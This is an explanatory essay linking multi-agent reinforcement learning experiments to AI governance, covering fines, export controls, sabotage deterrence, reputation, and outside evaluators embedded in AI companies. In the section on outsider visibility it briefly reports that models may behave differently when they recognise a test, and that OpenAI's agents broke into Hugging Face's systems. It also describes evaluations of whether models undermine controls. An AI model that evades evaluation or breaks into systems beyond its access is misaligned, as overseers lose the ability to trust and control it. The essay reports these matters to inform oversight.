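The agents played two games that require both effort and agreement. In one, sixteen agents plant berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. The agents do best if they settle on one colour, but each would rather eat than plant. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two types of pollution, in which apples don't grow if the agents clean both types equally. In both games, a first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. If the target is hit again soon afterwards,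 it loses 10 points and is removed for another 25 steps.

The new agents earned more than ordinary learners in both games, averaged over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. They fired about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from whom they hit rather than from punishing less. In the berry game, agents were more likely to be hit if they did not plant or planted a colour other than the dominant one.

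However, early chance events sometimes made blue the dominant colour, and the group then enforced it even though none of the agents preferred it. This mechanism makes agents enforce a common standard, but it doesn't ensure that the standard is good.

It also depends on two features of the simulation. First, an agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, or turns grey if the agent has eaten instead, so free-riders are easy to recognise. AI developers carry no such mark, and finding out that one has skipped a test takes an inspection or a leak. Second, the researchers rewarded the agents for punishing. Companies have no comparable incentive, although a government can give a regulator one by making enforcement its job.

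In one follow-up test, agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves still did better than ordinary learners in the cleaning game, but not as well as agents with the public record. If regulators publish their reasons for a penalty, companies that were not involved in the case may likewise learn from it.

### Practice on harmless rules

Agents need offenders to practise on if they are to learn to punish accurately. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, tested whether a pointless rule could provide that practice. Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of twelve, gathered berries of 24 colours, with each berry worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to get only 1 point for each further berry. The delay made it very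 hard for agents to learn which colour was poisonous.

The researchers compared three sets of rules. The first had no taboos. In the second, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent with a colour visible only to other agents. In the third, eating one particular harmless berry had the same effect. An agent that fired the beam lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. The shooter received those 35 points only if the target was marked, which gave it a net gain of 15.

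The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and they learned in stages. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berry, because they had no reason to obey the rule until others could enforce it.

Adding the pointless rule improved both enforcement and obedience. Late in training, agents in populations where two berries were forbidden ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents in populations where only one was. They also kept punishing accurately, while some populations with a single rule went back to punishing unmarked agents. But their total reward was higher only in the middle of training, because enforcing the pointless rule also reduced reward.

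Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, attribute the benefit of silly rules to a difference between learning to enforce rules and learning to obey them. Catching an offender is much the same task whatever the rule, so practice on one rule helps with the next. Obeying a rule requires recognising a particular berry, and that skill doesn't carry over to rules about other berries. They compare their system, which rewards agents for enforcing rules, with medieval Iceland, where an official declared people outlaws and anyone could then take their property.

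AI regulation has a similar problem with delay, since the harm from a careless decision may appear long afterwards. Enforcing minor requirements, such as publishing a safety policy on time, could give a regulator practice before a serious case comes up. But the agents practised over a vast number of encounters, while a regulator of a few large companies may see only a handful of cases a year. The programmers also knew which berry was poisonous, whereas AI regulators often have to decide what to forbid without knowing which practices are dangerous. Finally, the agents were not competing for a scarce resource, because berries were plentiful.

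### Penalties and rewards in a race

In the race model from the previous section, a penalty slows a developer down instead of taking points from it. Han and colleagues add developers that always work safely and slow down a rival after it has been unsafe, perhaps by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge with it. Punishing a rival takes effort, so the punisher slows down too.

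Suppose the penalty reduces both speeds by the same amount, x. The unsafe developer still wins the prize if x is less than its speed s, but it takes longer to do so. Using the same units as before, and ignoring the first round, its payoff against a punisher falls from 2s(1 − p) to 2(s − x)(1 − p), where p is the probability of disaster. The punisher gets 0, as any safe developer would against an unsafe one. Safe play with punishment therefore has the advantage over unsafe play when

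1 + 0 > 2(s − x)(1 − p) + s(1 − p), so p > 1 − 1/(3s − 2x).

(The formula printed in the paper contains 2Wr, but its own limiting cases require 2W/r, which leads to the result given here.)

At s = 1.5, the boundary is 0.78 without punishment. It falls to 0.71 if punishment reduces both developers' speeds by 0.5, and to 0.60 if it reduces them by 1. A reduction of 1.5 stops both developers and lowers the boundary to 0.33, which removes the dilemma zone.

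Punishment works in this model even though it slows the punisher as much as the target. A safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it gives up very little by slowing down further. A real company would still have customers and investors to lose. The model also has a second-order free-rider problem. When everyone is safe, developers that would never punish do just as well as those that would, and can replace them by chance. Unsafe developers can then spread again.

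Punishment can also lower welfare. Suppose it slows the punisher by only 0.1 and the target by 1. The punisher then moves at 0.9 and the unsafe developer at 0.5, so the punisher wins. At p = 0.2, two unsafe developers would earn 1.2 each and two safe ones 1 each. But a punisher earns about 1.8 against an unsafe rival, which gets nothing. Punishment therefore spreads, and everyone ends up with 1 instead of 1.2. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Such cases would be rarer if the model counted harm to the public, which it leaves out.

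They also tried rewards, in which a safe developer helps another safe one, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. If the help adds g to the recipient's speed and subtracts h from the giver's, safe play with rewards has the advantage over unsafe play when p > 1 − (1 + g − h)/(3s). With g = 3, h = 1.5 and s = 1.5, p must exceed 0.44. But a developer that accepts help and gives none always does better than one that helps, so helpers remain rare.

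Inside the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better only when they greatly reduced the giver's payoff and raised the recipient's by far more. At low risk, where unsafe development earned developers more, rewards did not suppress it as punishment did. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is known to be high. This makes sense if the main danger is slowing down useful technology, but it is less convincing if the unknown risk includes a catastrophe for people outside the industry.

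### Fines under AI laws

Public enforcement solves part of the second-order free-rider problem, because officials are paid to punish. Whether the penalties are large enough is a separate matter. A fine deters a company that cares about its average profit if

size of the fine × chance of detection > gain from the violation.

In Harvest, a fine of 50 for taking one apple works as long as the chance of being caught is above 2%.

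The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or about eleven days' turnover.

American state laws set much lower maximum fines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The table shows the largest gain that each maximum fine would deter.

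| | 2% chance of detection | 50% chance | Certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fining beam (50 points)** | 1 point | 25 points | 50 points |
| **EU AI Act, $50 billion turnover** | $30 million | $750 million | $1.5 billion |
| **New York, later violation** | $60,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| **California, one violation** | $20,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |

If the same company released a model three months early by skipping tests, and the model raised its sales by 10% during that time, it would gain $1.25 billion before costs. The maximum European fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 83%. At a 2% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $62.5 billion, more than the company's annual turnover. If skipping the tests also raised its chance of winning a $100 billion prize by five percentage points, its expected gain would rise by another $5 billion, and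 the maximum European fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

The calculation leaves out some things that make these laws stronger. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market, which is closer to a time-out than a fine. If the company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and loses all of them for three months, it loses $2.5 billion in revenue, more than the maximum fine. Some violations are also easier to detect than others. Anyone can see that a company has failed to publish a safety policy, but bad testing of a model can stay hidden. California's law protects employees who report dangers, which should raise the chance of discovering hidden violations.

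As of early October 2026, none of these laws appears to have led to a fine against a leading AI developer. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Authorities have used older laws against other kinds of conduct. In December 2024, Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million for breaching privacy rules in its handling of personal data, and OpenAI challenged the decision. A privacy fine is little evidence of whether governments will punish unsafe development.

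Governments can also free-ride on each other. A country that delays a dangerous model bears the burden of the delay, while much of the safety benefit goes to people elsewhere. A country that enforces nothing may attract the companies that others punish. Fines also cannot deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to collect them, unless the authorities act before it happens.

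### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the limits several times. Large models need many of these chips, so the controls can slow Chinese developers without fining them. Companies that break American export rules do face fines. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed in 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

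Export controls have some advantages over fines. Chips are physical goods, and only a few companies can make the best ones or the machines that produce them, so a government can limit the supply without inspecting anyone's safety work. Fewer chips may also mean fewer developers near the frontier, much as fewer agents picked apples while some were out of play. The argument that best fits the race models is that a larger lead gives the leader time to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most its lead divided by the enmity between the teams.

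But the controls apply to a whole country, regardless of how safely its companies work, so a Chinese developer cannot escape them by testing its models more thoroughly. In this respect, the controls resemble the lone armed agent's control of its territory more than a fine for overpicking. A government could turn them into a conditional penalty by offering to relax them in return for verified safety measures, but the basic rules contain no such offer.

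The leader also might not use the extra time for safety. American companies compete with one another as well as with Chinese ones, so a larger national lead doesn't necessarily give any one company a larger lead over its closest rival. The controls may increase enmity too. If a lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the highest safety level the leader can maintain falls from 0.40 to 0.33.

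Export controls may also become less effective over time. Smugglers have brought restricted chips into China, and the controls give Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own. The controls also hurt companies in the country that imposes them. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in early 2025 after the United States restricted a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. China can respond by limiting exports of rare-earth minerals, as it did in 2025. In Harvest, a fine takes fifty times as much reward from the target as from the shooter, but nobody knows the equivalent ratio for export controls.

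The case for controls is therefore strongest if the aim is to delay a particular rival. Controls can make developers more careful only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety and the excluded side can regain access by behaving well.

### Threats of sabotage

A state could also try to stop a rival's project directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the major powers can already do this, and calls the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. If one state appeared close to gaining control over the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. The paper argues that no state would try to gain such control, because it would expect this response.

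The threat resembles the time-out beam, since it works by stopping the project. Suppose success would be worth G to a state, sabotage would stop the project with probability q, and a sabotaged project would cost the state L. If the state gets nothing by staying out, it is deterred when

(1 − q)G < qL, so q > G/(G + L).

If a state would lose as much from having its AI project sabotaged as it would gain from the project succeeding, sabotage has to work more than half the time to deter it. If it would lose only a tenth as much, sabotage has to work 91% of the time. A state that expects AI to give it a permanent advantage would value success very highly, so only a very reliable threat would deter it.

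Reliable punishment requires knowing what the rival is doing. Large data centres are hard to hide, but an improvement in algorithms can be invisible from outside, and a state can spread its computing over many sites or protect copies of its model. A cyberattack may also cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A military strike could do more lasting damage, but between nuclear powers it could start a war that destroys both.

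Supporters of the idea reply that states can reduce these dangers by agreeing on what would provoke an attack, allowing some inspection and building data centres far from cities. The first of these matters most for restraint. The threat works as a punishment if a state can avoid sabotage by staying below a known limit. But if rivals might attack any project that is ahead of theirs, holding back doesn't protect the state, and it has a reason to hide its work and finish quickly.

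## Reputation and being seen to contribute

Thinking less of a neighbour who never helps takes almost no effort, unlike fining or sabotaging them, and it may be enough to make them help if they care what others think. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* by having both trained agents and human volunteers play Cleanup, the river-cleaning game.

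### A penalty for doing less than the others

Each agent has a contribution level, c, which falls by 3% at every step and rises by 1 whenever the agent cleans. An agent that cleans 30% of the time has a level of about 10. If it stops cleaning, the level halves in about 23 steps, so an agent's reputation reflects only what it has done recently.

The agents earn points for apples as usual, but they also receive an intrinsic reward that compares their own level with the group's average, c̄:

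intrinsic reward = −α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

The weight α applies to agents that have done less than the average, and β to those that have done more. The researchers drew each agent's α at random from between 2.4 and 3.0, and its β from between 0.16 and 0.20. With the middle values, 2.7 and 0.18, and an average of 10, an agent at 4 loses 2.7 × 6 = 16.2, while an agent at 14 loses 0.18 × 4 = 0.72. The large penalty represents the worry of looking worse than one's peers, and the small one the dislike of doing other people's share.

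The formula doesn't reward cleaning itself. Five agents that never clean all match the average and lose nothing. Cleaning spreads because the weight on being below the average is much larger than the weight on being above it. Suppose all five agents are at 10 and one moves up to 11, which raises the average to 10.2. That agent is now 0.8 above the average and loses 0.14, but each of the others is 0.2 below it and loses 0.54 until it catches up. If the agent had dropped to 9 instead, it would have lost 2.16 and the others only 0.04 each. So when one agent happens to clean more, the others have a reason to follow, but they have little reason to copy an agent that cleans less.

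### Known and anonymous players

The human experiment had 120 participants in 24 groups of five. Every group played seven episodes of about two minutes under each of two conditions, with half the groups starting in each. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and five bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players looked alike and participants saw only their own bar. Participants earned half a penny per point.

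The researchers trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition. Agents in the anonymous population had the same concern for reputation, but the information they received about one another's cleaning was full of noise. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* gives the group averages per episode:

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
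|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective return** | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| **Steps spent cleaning** | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |

Being identifiable raised the collective return by 25% among people and by 78% among agents. (The scores of people and agents are not comparable with each other, because people played longer episodes in which apples and pollution appeared at different rates.)

In both cases the groups shared the work by taking turns at the river rather than each looking after one stretch. The researchers scored turn-taking from 0, where one member makes every trip, to 1, where the other four all go before anyone goes again. Among agents, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.75 when they were identifiable. People also took turns more when they were identifiable, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. Turn-taking is probably easy to learn because a player who sees a cleaner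 come back to the orchard can tell that the apples will soon stop growing unless someone else goes.

AI developers would find it harder to share a burden this way. A player who cleans now can pick apples later, but the race may be over before a developer that slows down first gets its turn to speed up.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior* appeared four years after McKee and colleagues' paper and reports the same experiment. The number of participants, the test statistics and the graphs are the same, and the captions credit the graphs to earlier work. But it interprets the results more cautiously. It does not claim that reputation led people to cooperate, and it acknowledges that a model with a different mechanism might fit the data equally well.

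At least two other explanations are plausible. Players in both conditions could fine one another, giving up 4 points to take 40 from someone else, and it is much easier to fine the right person when everyone has a different colour. The bars may also have helped people see whose turn it was. In favour of the reputation explanation, participants said afterwards that they had worried more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale, against 1.8 when anonymous). The paper's claim that anonymity "destroys" cooperation is too strong, since the anonymous human groups still earned 80% as much as the identifiable ones.

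The experiment also changed two things at once, adding colours that identified the players and bars that showed what each had done, so we can't separate their effects. This matters for the analogy because everyone knows who the leading AI developers are, but nobody has a comparable display of how much safety work each one does.

### What outsiders can see

Reputation can restrain a developer only if others can measure what it does and it cares what they find. In the simulation, the program counted every cleaning step correctly, and the researchers built the concern for reputation into the reward. The human players had their own concern for reputation but still relied on the program to count. All of the players also knew that cleaning was the contribution that mattered. AI developers disagree about which precautions matter most, and they do most of the measuring themselves.

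The main public record is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and testing. The developer chooses the tests and writes the report, but a rival can check some of its claims by using the released model.

A developer can see far less of what a competitor is doing before a model is released than after. Chip orders, building work, job advertisements and leaks may reveal that the competitor is preparing a large training run. They show how much it is spending on speed, but not whether it stopped the run when something went wrong, or how long it tested the model before its own staff began to use it.

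Some of the most serious dangers arise in this hidden period. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The article's example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

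Disclosing incidents could fill part of this gap, but incident counts can mislead. Suppose one developer has 50 incidents and catches 80% of them, while another has 100 and catches 10%. If both disclose everything they find, the first reports 40 and the second reports 10, even though the first had fewer incidents and better monitoring. Cleanup doesn't have this problem, because an agent's record there doesn't get worse when it looks harder at the river.

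### Can a rating be gamed?

Independent organisations have tried to turn these disclosures into grades. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index, in which the highest grade in July 2025 was Anthropic's C+. Some of its evidence comes from a questionnaire that the companies fill in themselves. When asked about outside testing, OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes and three independent groups, and anyone can check that answer with the testers. Another question covered drills in which a company quickly withdraws a model, including from its own staff, but outsiders can't easily confirm that such a drill took place or how well it went.

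Other ratings measure openness. The index described in the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gives a company a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can opt out. This helps website owners, but a company can earn the point without making its models any safer.

Suppose that outsiders can see only a fifth of safety work, and that a typical developer does 10 units of it, of which 2 are visible. If another developer does 4 units and the same fraction is visible, outsiders see 0.8. With the weights used above, its penalty falls from 16.2 to 3.24, because outsiders can't see most of its shortfall. If it then moves all 4 units into the visible part, it appears to do twice as much as the typical developer while doing less than half as much.

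Grades that only rank companies against each other share another weakness with the formula. If the whole industry does very little, no company falls behind. A fixed standard avoids this problem. The Future of Life Institute gave the best company only a C+, which suggests that it was not simply grading on a curve.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more direct way to measure what developers do. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with offices, badges, laptops and access like an employee's. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a "great idea" and promised to do the same.

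It would be a large change from earlier practice. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes the early work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, as informal pilots, for which companies gave it some private access and free computing. By 2026, METR was also reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR could draw on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions, but it was still commenting on an account that Anthropic had written.

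Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their findings. The company can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators on a lower tier have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

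OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations, each with its own task. The terms at the two companies differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
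| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls | Four months, and OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with models, documents and staff that OpenAI has approved |
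| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics quickly said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four teams seemed to be able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of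 evaluators and is glad the work is happening, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman pledged.

The publication terms are better than these complaints suggest. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work publicly as essential to the agreement. That right at least lets readers tell whether the evaluators found no problem or couldn't examine the question.

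Access is also of limited use without time. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'. A team that stays for four months can do better, but it will still see only a sample of what a large developer's models do.

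### Who does the grading?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, whereas players in Cleanup couldn't choose who counted their cleaning. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. An evaluator that wants to be invited back also has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, according to a TechCrunch report cited in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't replace them with others it prefers.

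Money is a smaller problem for some evaluators than for others. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it less dependent on the companies it assesses, although it still needs their permission for access. Goodfire has closer commercial ties to the industry. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea.

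The companies have reasons to limit access. Anthropic argues it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can also be attacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one of which involved the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

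A rival would most want to know about a developer's computing power and training, because they show whether the developer has sped up. An evaluator's report may reassure the public that a model is under control without revealing anything to competitors about the pace of development. The report may also come late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a cheating firm's lead grows for as long as its progress stays hidden. If evaluators published a report only after a four-month assessment, the lead would have four months to grow, unless they could raise the alarm sooner.

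The reports will also be hard to compare. Agents in Cleanup could tell whether they were above or below average because the program measured them all the same way. METR comes closest to a shared evaluator, since it works with both companies, but it has broad access to one and a narrower task at the other. If OpenAI's report lists fewer problems than Anthropic's, the reason could be better conduct or a narrower search.

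### Do customers, staff and investors care?

Even perfect measurement changes nothing if a poor grade has no consequences. The company in the earlier example gained $1.25 billion by skipping tests, so a bad grade would have to cost it 2.5% of its $50 billion in annual sales to cancel that gain. If outsiders had only a one-in-two chance of noticing, the loss would have to be 5%.

Customers may not react that strongly. A business that buys an AI model has good reason to care whether the model leaks data or makes mistakes, but much less reason to care about a danger that falls mostly on other people, or about what happened during training, as long as the finished product works. There is little evidence so far that buyers change suppliers because of a safety grade.

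Employees know more than customers, and the few who can build the best models are hard to replace. ABC News reports that industry leaders agreed in September 2026 that development should slow down, after a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. The resignation may not have caused the agreement, but it suggests that staff respond to more than a company's rank, since Anthropic had received the best grade in the safety index a year earlier. Pressure from staff could be more effective if evaluators can talk freely to them, which is a good reason to be concerned about rules on whom evaluators may interview.

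Investors give AI companies reasons both to be careful and to race. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, so it may expect investors to value safety, or at least to dislike unresolved trouble. But investors also pay for growth. In Cleanup, the only reputation that mattered was for cleaning, whereas a company has a reputation for being ahead as well as for being careful.

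Governments can also punish a bad record. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI also said that its new assessments support commitments it had made under an accord with the White House. Legal and political pressure may therefore explain the programme at least as well as a wish to look responsible. Lawsuits can also discourage honesty, because a company that expects a court to count its recorded incidents has a reason to record fewer, unless the law punishes concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves.

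The benefits of a good reputation also take time to arrive. One theory behind the formula is that generous people gain later because others choose them as partners. A developer that expects to win a decisive lead within a year or two has less use for partners after that, so it may care less about its reputation just as its models become most dangerous.

### States

Governments already help evaluate AI companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements under which the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute help test the company's systems. A British body can therefore examine an American company's models, though in this case the company agreed and the two countries are close allies.

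International reporting is less demanding. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, part of a scheme that grew out of the G7 group of wealthy democracies, organisations describe their own practices. When asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks, one participant answered "yes". The framework gives governments a common set of questions, but such answers don't show how well an organisation carries out the practice.

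A government's own AI projects are even harder to observe. A company eventually has to show its products to customers, while a state can keep a military system secret for as long as it likes. A state may also see disclosure as dangerous, because publishing safety test results could reveal what a system can do or how to attack it. The threat of sabotage is another reason for secrecy.

Amodei compared limits on AI with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. Satellites could count missile silos, and they can also find large data centres. But a company can use the same data centre to serve customers one week and train a dangerous model the next, and satellite images don't show which it is doing. Evaluators inside could tell the difference, but a government would be reluctant to give a rival's experts the kind of access METR has at Anthropic, since it would have to assume that some of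 them were spies.

States may care what allies, neutral countries and their own voters think of them, but unlike companies, they can't lose customers to a more careful rival. An ally that depends on a country for protection may tolerate a lot of carelessness from it, and a government may value a reputation for strength more than one for caution. Unless an agreement lets inspectors in, a state has to judge how careful a rival is largely by what the rival says about itself.

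## Aversion to unequal outcomes

Hughes and colleagues penalised agents for unequal results. An agent lost reward for earning more than the others, as a model of guilt, or for earning less, as a model of envy. Three years later, McKee and colleagues penalised agents for contributing less than the others. Results are often easier to observe than contributions. For example, outsiders can follow an AI company's sales and try its latest model without knowing how carefully the company built it.

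### A formula for guilt and envy

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the underlying formula in 1999 to explain why people in experiments often give up money to make outcomes fairer. In one such experiment, a person receives some money and decides how much to give an anonymous stranger. A selfish person would give nothing, but most people give between 10% and 50%.

If player i of N players receives rᵢ, Fehr and Schmidt's formula for its utility is

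Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over all the other players j. The α term is envy (disadvantageous inequity aversion) and the β term is guilt (advantageous inequity aversion). Fehr and Schmidt expected α to be larger than β, because most people mind being behind more than being ahead.

In Harvest and Cleanup, agents receive rewards at different times. An agent that has just eaten an apple is ahead for one step of a neighbour that ate one a moment earlier, which doesn't mean much. Hughes and colleagues therefore replace each r inside the sums with a running total that fades over time:

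eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly old rewards fade. Every agent can see every other agent's running total.

If γλ is 0.95, an apple loses half its weight in about 14 steps. An agent that eats an apple every second step then has a total of about 10, and one that eats every fifth step has about 4. Suppose one agent has a total of 10 and four have 4, with the weights that worked best in the experiments, α = 5 and β = 0.05. The leader is 6 ahead of each of the others, so guilt reduces its reward by 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 per step. Each of the others is 6 behind the leader and level with the other three, so envy reduces its reward by 5 × 6/4 = 7.5 per step.

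The leader eats 0.5 apples per step, so a loss of 0.3 from guilt removes more than half its reward. The remaining 0.2 equals what the others eat, so the leader gains nothing by being ahead.

Envy makes the fining beam worth using. Suppose one laggard, with envy but no guilt, fines the leader. The leader's total falls to −40 and the shooter's to 3. The shooter no longer envies the leader, but it now envies the other three laggards, who didn't fire and are each 1 ahead, and this lowers its reward by 3.75. Including the 1 it gave up to fire, it loses 4.75 in that step, instead of the 7.5 it would have lost by not firing. Envy therefore overcomes second-order free-riding.

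### What worked in each game

Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately, in groups of five.

| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleanup** | Large improvement, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning, but most of the group had to feel guilt | No improvement |
| **Harvest** | Small improvement, even when all five agents felt guilt | Large improvement, even with only one envious agent, but heavy losses to fines |

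Their explanation is that the two games call for different behaviour. In Cleanup, an agent can reduce its guilt most quickly by cleaning the river, because that produces apples for the others, and it soon learns this by trial and error. Envious agents can fine those who stay in the orchard, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

Harvest calls for restraint instead. An agent's guilt there depends on where the apples are, which changes constantly, so it is a poor guide to how much to pick. A fine discourages overpicking at the right time and place. However, each fine takes a total of 51 points from the two agents, equal to 51 apples, so the groups with envious agents lost much of what they had saved.

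Delaying the intrinsic reward removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest. Guilt and envy help because they penalise selfish behaviour as soon as it happens, while the damage to the apples comes later.

The paper's appendix also shows why guilt has to be widespread. Suppose that in the short run cooperators earn c and defectors earn more, d, and that a fraction x of the group cooperates. The average reward is d − x(d − c), so a defector is x(d − c) above average. If it loses w for each point above average, it is left with

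d − w · x · (d − c),

which is less than c when x > 1/w. With w = 2, guilt makes cooperation the better choice once more than half the group cooperates. Below that level, most agents are defecting, and a defector is too close to the average to lose much.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit. An agent with guilt but no envy isn't penalised for having less than others, so it will go on cleaning for a neighbour that never helps. Envy can lead agents to harm neighbours that have done nothing wrong. In a separate two-player game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed the apples of a neighbour that had started with more, although they gained no apples themselves.

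### Promises to share the winnings

A pledge to give away part of the prize could make pulling ahead less valuable to an AI developer, as guilt does for agents in Cleanup. In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause", under which a company promises in advance to give away a large part of any extraordinarily large profits, such as profits equal to 1% of the world's economic output. No leading developer appears to have adopted one in that form.

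OpenAI used to have a similar arrangement, which capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its nonprofit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. The nonprofit still benefits from OpenAI's growth through its shares, which are worth nearly $200 billion according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by two advocacy groups. In March, the nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, it also has a right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

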